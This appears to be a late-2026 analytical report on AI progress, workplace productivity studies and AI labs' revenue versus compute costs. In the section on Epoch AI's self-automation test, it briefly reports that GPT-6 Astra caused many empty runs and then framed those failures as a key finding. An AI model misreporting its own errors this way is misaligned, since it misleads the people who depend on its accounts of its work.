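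METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. If so, progress could keep accelerating as the models improve. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

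The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, that Anthropic's models may have started improving faster just because the company got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI's help with research had instead caused a second speed-up across the industry, the leading models should now be improving at four times the original rate, and they are not.

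Broader measures of capability don't show the sudden break that appears in the loss (prediction error) of OpenAI's models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. If so, a better base model might add less to the final product than its loss suggests.

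These explanations lead to different forecasts for 2027, but none of them implies that the models had stopped improving by the end of 2026.

### What the data centers are for

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote on December 4 that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in what models can do in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

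A training run of 10^26 operations would use at most about 30 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 needed. At the price and efficiency DeepSeek reported, it would cost about $170 million, or about 2 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Most of Anthropic's computing power must therefore go to something other than final training runs, chiefly serving customers and running experiments. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic uses different chips and pays different prices, but even a threefold error would not change this conclusion.

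Ord suspected in 2025 that progress per dollar was getting worse. Kaplan's account is evidence against that for individual training runs, because a lab advanced the frontier without an enormous run. Progress per dollar may still be getting worse for research as a whole. Anthropic's computing bill nearly quadrupled in a year, and nobody outside the company knows how much of that paid for experiments.

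Better algorithms don't make data centers unnecessary, because researchers have to train models to find out which ideas work. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if AI has already doubled the pace of research, a shortage of computing must limit research less than some economists thought. He adds that a shortage could still become a tight limit later, and that some improvements may appear only in very large models.

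For investors, a data center built on the assumption that every new model would need ten times the computing of the last now looks riskier than it did in 2023. One that serves paying customers depends instead on those customers continuing to pay.

### Wrong answers to easy questions

Marcus and Sutskever also complained that models do very well on hard problems but fail on simple ones. Models still fail on simple problems, though less often. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question, the average fell to 86 percent. Errors in seeing what was in an image accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers,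 and extra reasoning helped far less with those than with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

Models also still make up facts. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses, instead of admitting that it doesn't know, when it can't answer a question correctly. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of such questions, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The rate excludes questions answered correctly, so a model that got 60 out of 100 questions right and had a rate of 59 percent would have given about 24 wrong answers and admitted ignorance on the other 16.

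Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) that the rate of guessing was 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for the slightly older Gemini 4 Argon. Such large differences between leading models suggest that guessing is more a result of how each company trains and runs its models than a fixed limit of the technology.

The sceptics were also right to distrust benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, which has models fix real bugs in software, was long the standard test of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI said the test had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Scores were inflated because models had seen some of the problems in training, but many of the tests OpenAI audited also lowered scores by rejecting correct solutions. Even models that top the indexes can disappoint in use. *How good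 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tried on Epoch AI's own work met the standard it expects of employees.

### How the predictions have done

Several people on both sides made predictions that were dated, or at least clear enough to check. On the enthusiasts' side, *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, describes AI systems that take over AI research and soon far surpass people.

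| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sceptics** | | |
| Ilya Sutskever, December 2024 | Pretraining "as we know it" will end | Wrong so far |
| Gary Marcus, December 2024 | AI will not manage eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027 | Undecided |
| Yann LeCun, January 2025 | By 2030, nobody sensible will build AI systems around the current kind of language model | Undecided |
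| Andrej Karpathy, October 2025 | An agent that can work like an employee is about ten years away | Undecided |
| **Enthusiasts** | | |
| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | Low-budget rivals will soon find it harder to match the leading labs | Wrong so far |
| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | AI will surpass almost all people at almost everything, most likely in 2026 or 2027 | Undecided |
| Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | The best model will score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by August 2025 | Wrong (about 75%) |
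| Ajeya Cotra, January 2026 | The longest time horizon will be about 24 hours at the end of 2026 | Right (up to 27 hours) |
| Jakub Pachocki, November 2026 | An "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027 | Undecided |

None of the sceptics' predictions has clearly come true yet, but most of their deadlines are years away. The verdict on Sutskever's prediction is a little harsh, because he also expected other methods to carry progress forward, and for about a year they did. Marcus's bet is still open, although Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026 is directly relevant to one of the ten tasks.

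Enthusiasts set nearer deadlines for their predictions, so they have had more chances to be wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) describes having seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. *AI 2027* was too optimistic about coding scores, but Mowshowitz thinks AI has sped up AI research several months earlier than *AI 2027* predicted.

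Cotra, who now works at METR, decided in March that her forecast of 24 hours had been much too conservative. But METR's November figure was close to her forecast, though it came from a new set of tasks.

### Better models and the return on investment

Investors who bought AI shares at a price that assumed rapid progress need that progress just to earn an ordinary return. A breakthrough raises the value of an investment only if it is better than buyers already expected and the company can charge for it. Few customers will pay for a proof about fluid equations, for example, even a remarkable one.

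Fast progress also gives a lab less time to earn money from each model. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion developing a model and can charge extra for it until a rival catches up. If that takes a year, the model has to earn about $83 million a month above its running costs to recover the $1 billion. If it takes three months, roughly the recent lead of closed models over open-weight ones, it has to earn about $333 million a month, and the lab then has to pay for the next model.

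Customers can afford such prices if using the models saves them more than it costs. A tenfold rise in time horizons could make such savings much more likely, but only where customers can hand over whole tasks and trust the results.

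## Whether capable models do paid work and raise productivity

In November 2026, the best AI agent could complete about 40% of a sample of real freelance projects, up from 2.5% a year earlier. Yet about 90% of executives surveyed in four countries around the start of 2026 said AI had not changed their firm's productivity, and US productivity growth in 2025 was close to its long-run average. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a model can finish a task without saving anyone money, a worker can save time without the firm producing more, and much of the evidence from firms predates the best models.

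### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can do paid work from start to finish, using 240 projects already completed by professionals, mostly freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took over 100 hours and cost more than $10,000.

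An agent receives the client's instructions and the files that the professional worked from. Trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The agent's score is the share of projects on which they judge its work at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. Evaluators who instead judged the work as a whole agreed with one another more than 94 percent of the time.

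In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the projects. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, calculated that Manus would have earned $1,720, or 1.2 percent of the $143,991 on offer. Its share of the money was smaller than its share of the projects because it succeeded mainly on cheap ones. About 46 percent of the agents' failed submissions fell below a professional standard, and 36 percent had incomplete or malformed files, such as truncated videos or empty folders.

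A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3 percent of the projects, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both a few months old, completed about 21 percent. These results are some of the best evidence that AI also improves at work a computer can't grade, because people judged the projects and many involved design, video and other work outside programming. The models are also unlikely to have seen the answers, since Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the 240 projects private.

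The index is easier than a freelancer's job in one respect, because real clients change their minds and forget to mention things. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to the client and made sure the instructions contained enough information to do the work.

Someone also has to check the work before it saves any money. Suppose a client lets an agent try first and hires a freelancer if it fails. That is cheaper than going straight to the freelancer when

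*chance of success × freelancer's price > cost of running the agent + cost of checking its work*

For a $200 project, a 2.5 percent chance of success justifies spending at most $5 on the agent and the checking, and a 41.3 percent chance justifies about $83. If the checker earns $50 an hour and the agent costs almost nothing, $5 pays for six minutes of checking and $83 for about 100 minutes. Six minutes is hardly enough time to check the work, so the agents of 2025 were practically worthless for this purpose, while those of late 2026 may be worth trying. The formula assumes that the checker notices every failure and that a failed attempt is of no use to the freelancer.

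### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own work, which it could grade by the standard it applies to its staff. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee gets, and one attempt without human help.

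In the tests reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that this doesn't mean AI could do 65 percent of the work, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the result of every task. The requirements the models met also tended to be the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

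In the November round, GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 percent, but Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82 percent. Hong found that two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would, but not as well as an employee. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also rated their own output above better human work, which makes having a model check itself a less promising way to save on checking.

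Epoch AI had already dropped one task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on its first try. The group now partly automates making these charts in its daily work. In February, when one of its researchers tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task.

### Slower with AI, and sure of the opposite

Neither of these tests measures how much time AI saves a person who works with it. Early experiments on programmers found large savings, but some used artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server, and others counted lines of code, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR that avoided both problems.

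Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and reuse). They had worked on these projects for five years on average. After a developer described a task and predicted how long it would take, the researchers randomly allowed or barred the use of AI for it. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. The developers reported their own working times and recorded their screens so the researchers could check that they followed the rules.

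AI increased the time the developers needed by 19 percent. They had expected it to cut that time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted savings of almost 40 percent.

Sceptics have often cited this trial for more than it can support. It had only 16 participants, so the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. Only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before. The developers also knew their code extremely well and worked on projects with very high standards, so a tool could help them less than it would help a newcomer. Becker and colleagues wrote that the result did not mean AI was useless in other settings, or that later models would fail in this one. The developers' misjudgement of how AI affected their speed matters more for the rest of the evidence, because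 most surveys about AI ask people whether it helps them.

#### Nobody wants to be in the control group

METR began a second trial in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported problems with it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks in total.

| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, original developers | Late 2025, new developers |
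|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer estimates suggest that AI saved time, though neither rules out that it made no difference. The bigger problem was that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. One compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Another developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

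Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI, and that AI saves 4 percent of the time on six of them and 50 percent on the other four. If the developer submits only the six, the measured saving is 4 percent, while the true average is about 22 percent. METR (2026) therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound, though it acknowledges that the lower pay also deterred people. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

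*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, starts from an overall speed-up of 6 percent. The estimate rises to 20 percent under assumptions deliberately chosen to favor a large effect. Selection can therefore hide much of the speed-up, but a speed-up well above 20 percent would require more extreme assumptions.

METR has since used a design that doesn't deter people from joining, because everyone gets to use AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants did the same task and only the model differed. They had eight hours to make a script for training a model run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, chosen from a field where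 models are strong. It compared only the two models, so it can't establish how much faster either group was than people without AI.

### Code that waits for review

A developer who writes code faster doesn't necessarily help the company release more software, because someone else usually has to review the code first. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, task lists and calendar entries, to study this. Because the firms adopted AI at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at a firm that had just adopted it with changes over the same period at firms that had not.

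Both coding assistants and agents made developers more productive at writing code, but only part of that gain reached the firms' software output. With agents, review was the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for changes.

Suppose a feature takes six hours to write and two to review. An agent halves the writing time, but its code is harder to check, so review takes four hours. The total falls only from eight hours to seven. If the firm's reviewers were already fully booked, it would release fewer features than before until it found more reviewers.

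Counting finished code overstates what a firm gains from AI coding tools, because it leaves out the extra review time, bugs and incidents. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output. These growth rates don't prove that the harm outweighed the benefit, since a large percentage rise in something rare can still do little harm.

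### Where the 95 percent came from

In August 2025 newspapers and investors seized on the claim that 95 percent of companies' AI pilots fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. In the report's summary, the figure refers to organizations rather than pilots. The summary states that companies had invested $30 billion to $40 billion in generative AI and that 95 percent of organizations were "getting zero return".

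Fortune (2025), whose story helped spread the claim, wrote that the researchers interviewed 150 leaders, surveyed 350 employees and examined 300 publicly known AI projects. The report itself lists a smaller sample, made up of interviews at 52 organizations, survey answers from 153 senior leaders and the 300 projects. Either way, the sample was not representative of companies.

The definition of success also changed as the claim spread. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes a passage in which the successful 5 percent are pilots "extracting millions in value" and the rest have no measurable effect on profit and loss. Fortune described the 5 percent as pilots that achieve rapid revenue growth. A pilot that saved every employee an hour a week would probably fail both tests unless someone had measured what the hour was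 worth.

According to Rossman Partners' *State of AI Report by MIT*, 60 percent of organizations had evaluated an AI system built for business use, 20 percent had run a pilot, and 5 percent had put a system into production. If these are successive stages, a quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot went on to use the system, and the failure rate was 75 percent. The 80 percent of organizations that never ran a pilot don't count as failures. General tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot did better, since about 80 percent of organizations had tried them and about 40 percent had deployed them.

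Investors read the report as a verdict on AI as a whole, but Fortune (2025) pointed out a few days later that this was not quite what the research had found. The report attributed the failures to brittle workflows, tools that didn't learn from their context, and a poor fit with the way people worked. These causes fit Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of slow diffusion better than the claim that the models had reached their limits. A 75 percent failure rate would still be bad news for anyone expecting quick revenue from business customers, but the figure is shaky because it comes from a small sample in the first half of 2025.

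### What executives report

Better surveys followed, and the most careful one was also discouraging. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. They designed the survey to represent firms in each country and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. About 70 percent of firms had adopted AI, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. But 89 percent reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90 percent reported none on employment, as People Matters summarized the March revision. (The February version had said "over 80%" for both.)

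The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, with output 0.8 percent higher and employment 0.7 percent lower. The productivity gain works out to nearly half a percentage point a year, about seven times Acemoglu's estimate and somewhat below the central estimate of Aghion and Bunel. The comparison is loose, because the executives were probably thinking of output per worker, while the economists estimated total factor productivity. The executives were also forecasting, and most had seen no effect so far. Employees in a separate survey, however, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

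For *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), McKinsey collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries between May 4 and June 8, 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Some 37 percent of respondents said AI had contributed to their organization's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier, but eight in ten said it had improved their own productivity.

McKinsey's 37 percent and the 11 percent in *Firm Data on AI* can both be true. McKinsey's respondents chose to answer an online survey, and more than a third worked for organizations with over $1 billion in annual revenue. A large organization can easily find one department where AI has added to profit, even if the effect on the whole firm is too small to notice. The lack of growth between the two McKinsey surveys is harder for optimists to explain, because the models improved a great deal in that year.

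One explanation is that few firms had made much use of the new abilities. Only 10 percent of McKinsey's respondents said their organizations were scaling up agents in software engineering, where agents work best, and 3 percent said so for manufacturing. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites US Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, but over 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do. The overall share is far below the 70 percent that Yotzov and colleagues found, probably in large part because most American businesses are very small.

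Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16 percent used it daily. In an August survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five workers said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was data analysis, which 7.1 percent of respondents named. The finding does not show that anyone lost a job, and the survey did not measure whether the AI did the work well.

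### The national statistics

If AI is already making a large part of the workforce much more productive, the effect should eventually appear in national productivity figures. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow complained that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and Fortune (2026) suggested in February that the same was happening with AI. That month Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who proposed the J-curve, argued in the Financial Times that the gains from AI had begun to appear, and estimated that US productivity had grown about 2.7 percent in 2025.

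Labor productivity is output per hour worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports its quarterly growth at an annual rate, which is how much productivity would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. For the third quarter of 2025 it first reported 4.9 percent, the fastest in two years, and later revised this to 5.2 percent. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked the jump to heavy business investment in AI. But growth in the fourth quarter was only 1.8 percent, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, and average productivity in 2025 was 2.1 percent higher than in 2024, compared with average growth of about 2 percent a year since 1947.

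Ordinary productivity growth overall doesn't rule out an effect from AI, because nobody knows what growth would have been without it. The effect would also be hard to detect at this stage. If the 16 percent of employees who use AI every day each saved a tenth of their working time, and their employers turned all of that time into extra output, productivity would rise by about 1.6 percent. Spread over three years, that is roughly half a percentage point a year, much smaller than the 3.4-point fall in measured growth between the third and fourth quarters of 2025.

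Data revisions can also hide a productivity gain as small as the one Acemoglu expects from AI. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of average productivity growth in the current business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year, largely because people had worked fewer hours than it had thought. Its estimates of output through the third quarter of 2025 did not change. The revision was about three times as large as Acemoglu's expected yearly gain.

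#### Making AI or using it

Some of the growth that people credit to AI comes from building it. A company that builds a data center adds to GDP that year, even if no one ever uses it profitably. News reports that link a quarter's high productivity growth to AI investment can therefore be correct without showing whether AI helps the people who use it.

The statistics may also miss part of the AI industry. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* presents an estimate by Juniewicz and colleagues that official figures have understated US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the income Nvidia generates in the country. Nvidia's contribution is hard to record because it designs its chips but pays other companies to make them. Juniewicz and colleagues think the gap could widen to 2 points by 2028.

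If they are right, measured productivity is too low by a similar amount, because the statistics already count the hours Nvidia's employees work. But the missing income is what customers paid for chips, and a corrected GDP figure would include it even if every one of those customers lost money. The correction therefore can't show whether the spending on AI will pay off.

### Why the answers differ

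Much of the disagreement comes from when the studies were done. METR's first trial used models from early 2025, when the longest time horizon was about an hour. *Firm Data on AI* covers three years that ended around January 2026, just after Karpathy and other programmers began to hand most of their coding to agents. McKinsey closed its survey five months before Anthropic reported that a model could complete 41 percent of the freelance projects. So none of these studies can measure what firms gain from the models of late 2026, and firms will also need time to reorganize around those models.

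Old data can't explain everything, because McKinsey's respondents already had much better models than a year earlier. Wishful thinking may explain part of the difference between the gains they reported for themselves and their firms' results. METR's developers were experts timing their own work, and they still misjudged the effect of AI by 39 percentage points, so office workers answering a survey from memory are unlikely to be more accurate. Executives can also overlook real gains. In a firm of 1,000 people, a 1 percent productivity gain equals the work of ten employees, which would be easy to miss over three years in which prices, staff and products all changed.

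Profit is a poor measure of productivity. If competition forces firms to pass their savings from AI on to customers, as Covello expected, the whole industry could become more productive even though each firm told McKinsey that AI had not raised its profits. The labs' revenue can therefore grow while profits stay flat at the firms that buy AI. But a firm that sees no benefit in its accounts may be quicker to cut its AI budget in a bad year.

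Differences in quality can bias all these measurements in either direction. Some developers in METR's second trial said that their code differed in quality when they used AI, or that they added different amounts of testing and documentation. Measuring only time misses the benefit when AI helps someone write better documentation in the same number of hours, and it overstates the benefit when AI helps them finish sooner but the code breaks three months later.

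The time people spend checking AI's work may explain more than any of these, because the savings vary with how much checking is needed. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours. If AI drafts it and the employee spends six hours finding and fixing mistakes, the firm saves four hours. If the draft needs only two hours of checking, the firm saves eight, and if it needs none, the firm saves all ten. A model that meets 82 percent of an employer's requirements can still leave most of the work to a person, who has to find the 18 percent it missed. Hong and colleagues expect the economic effect to grow as models pass the standard for one task after another, as Fable 5.1 did with Epoch AI's charts.

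## Whether revenue is catching up with cost

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue covered about 97 percent of its operating costs and OpenAI's covered about 43 percent. Both companies were growing very fast until October, when OpenAI's growth apparently stopped. If companies keep building data centers at the 2026 rate, then to pay for those data centers the two labs may have to double their revenue every year until 2029 or 2030.

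### Two labs in the same quarter

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because they come from the prospectus it filed in October and amended on November 2. OpenAI is private, so its figures come from documents and people that newspapers cite. Most of the OpenAI figures below appeared in a Wall Street Journal report, which 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) summarizes.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
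|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| Operating result including pay in shares | $0.6 billion loss | $13.5 billion loss |

The adjusted results leave out pay in shares and, for Anthropic, the matching of employees' donations. They also leave out the losses that made headlines in October. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The company had borrowed through notes that lenders can exchange for shares. As the shares rose in value, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss although it paid out no cash.

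OpenAI's revenue rose by about $3.3 billion between the second and third quarters, but its adjusted costs rose by about $4.1 billion. Its adjusted loss therefore grew, even though the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09.

Anthropic's computing costs also rose sharply, from about $5.6 billion in the second quarter (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*) to $9.9 billion in the third. The increase equaled about 80 percent of the additional revenue that quarter, compared with about a third in the previous quarter. According to the filing, as quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), $5.0 billion of the third-quarter computing came from expensive short-term contracts. If those contracts cost just 13 percent more than long-term ones, the extra cost would explain the whole operating loss.

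Anthropic had 42 cents of each dollar of revenue left after paying for all its computing. Some of that computing went to research and training, so the margin on serving customers must be higher than 42%, before other costs such as payments to resellers.

Competition was already lowering prices. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that price cuts and discounts had reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without those cuts and discounts, revenue would have grown 52 percent instead of 47 percent, assuming customers had used Claude just as much at the higher prices.

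### Three answers to one question

Figures for Anthropic's annual revenue in autumn 2026 range from about $35 billion to $80 billion, depending on the method. The company booked about $35 billion in the twelve months to the end of September. Multiplying its third-quarter revenue by four gives $68 billion. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that the run rate had reached $80 billion by the end of October.

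All three figures can be right for a company growing this fast, but only the first is money the company has earned in a year. The run rate is the most useful for judging whether Anthropic can pay next year's bills, but it is also the least certain, because customers may not keep spending at their most recent rate. About 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 depended on how much customers used its models.

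OpenAI's run rate is harder to interpret. The company adds its subscription income to a projection of how much customers will use its products in a year, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates the figure.

A run rate can also stop growing before booked revenue does. If OpenAI's run rate stays at $50 billion throughout the fourth quarter, the company will book $12.5 billion in revenue, 25 percent more than in the third. Someone who saw only the quarterly results would think the company was still growing quickly.

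### OpenAI's flat autumn

On December 4, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, described a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's plan. The report attributed this partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but OpenAI released that model in mid-November, so it can't explain a slow October. Forlini also mentions growing competition from Google and Anthropic.

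Press reports disagree about how far OpenAI had missed its target. In November, Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) reported that the October figure of $50 billion was $20 billion short of what OpenAI had told investors a month before. But 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) describes the $70 billion as a forecast for the end of the year, which fits the other numbers better. Steady growth from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December would have put OpenAI at about $63 billion by the end of November, and $50 billion is 20 percent below that.

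The data company TickerTrends also saw a slowdown in its own estimates. *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI’s ARR Growth* (TickerTrends, 2026) put growth at 1.9 percent between October 2 and November 25. That figure depends heavily on the starting date, because the estimate had jumped by 9 percent in the eight days before October 2. Measured from September 24, growth was about 12 percent.

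Two months is a short time, and some parts of OpenAI's business were growing. The company said its enterprise business had doubled in the third quarter, and its president said enterprises now supplied more than half of revenue. 虎嗅网 reports that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users and that its advertising run rate had risen from $2 billion to $3 billion. But advertising was still about 6 percent of total revenue, so another billion dollars of it would raise the total by only 2 percent.

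A flat run rate is a bigger problem for OpenAI than it would be for most companies because its spending is still growing. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI will spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, about 80 percent above its earlier forecast, and another $40 billion more than it takes in during 2027.

### Counting the same dollar three times

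Adding up the AI revenue that companies report overstates what customers pay. Suppose a customer spends $100 on Claude. Anthropic books $100 and, at its third-quarter rate, spends $58 on computing. If it rents all of that from a cloud company, the cloud company books $58. About $35 of that covers the cost of servers, and the chipmaker and other suppliers booked that amount as revenue when they delivered them. Together the companies report about $193 of revenue, but the customer paid only $100.

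OpenAI's accounts for 2025 show $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs, and it paid close to half of those costs to Microsoft, one of its investors, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers. Growth in Microsoft's cloud business is weak evidence that people are paying for AI if some of the money comes from OpenAI's investors.

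The labs' reported revenue can include commissions that other companies keep. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In June, before Anthropic published its accounts, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warned that booking gross revenue made Anthropic look larger than companies that book net revenue. If a marketplace keeps $20 of a $100 sale, a company that books gross revenue records $100 in revenue and a $20 cost, while one that books net revenue records $80. At that hypothetical commission, net accounting would lower Anthropic's total revenue by about 10 percent without changing its profit or loss.

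Future revenue can overlap too. Anthropic has promised Google's cloud business about $121 billion, and Google can expect that money only if Anthropic's customers or investors supply it. By the end of September, Anthropic had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of its own future sales, and it owes $69.8 billion for computing and infrastructure within the twelve months after that.

### Nvidia sells faster than the labs grow

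In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, and about 93 percent of it came from data centers, according to Xinhua. Its data-center sales of about $108 billion were four times the combined third-quarter revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Customers will use the equipment for years, so that ratio doesn't measure a shortfall. On the assumptions used earlier for $600 billion of equipment (a 10 percent return, five years of use, and half of revenue going to running costs), customers need about $57 billion a year in revenue from the equipment Nvidia sells in one quarter. Another quarter of equal sales would add the same amount to the annual revenue they need.

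Revenue from the two labs has been growing more slowly than that. Epoch AI put their combined run rate at $105 billion in August. Sacra's October estimate for Anthropic and the reported November figure for OpenAI add up to about $130 billion, an increase of $25 billion in roughly a quarter. Nvidia's other customers, such as Meta, would have to make up the remaining $32 billion through higher revenue or lower costs. They may well have done so, since AI can improve advertising and search without adding to reported AI revenue. But that makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the equipment is paying for itself.

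### When revenue would cover the yearly cost

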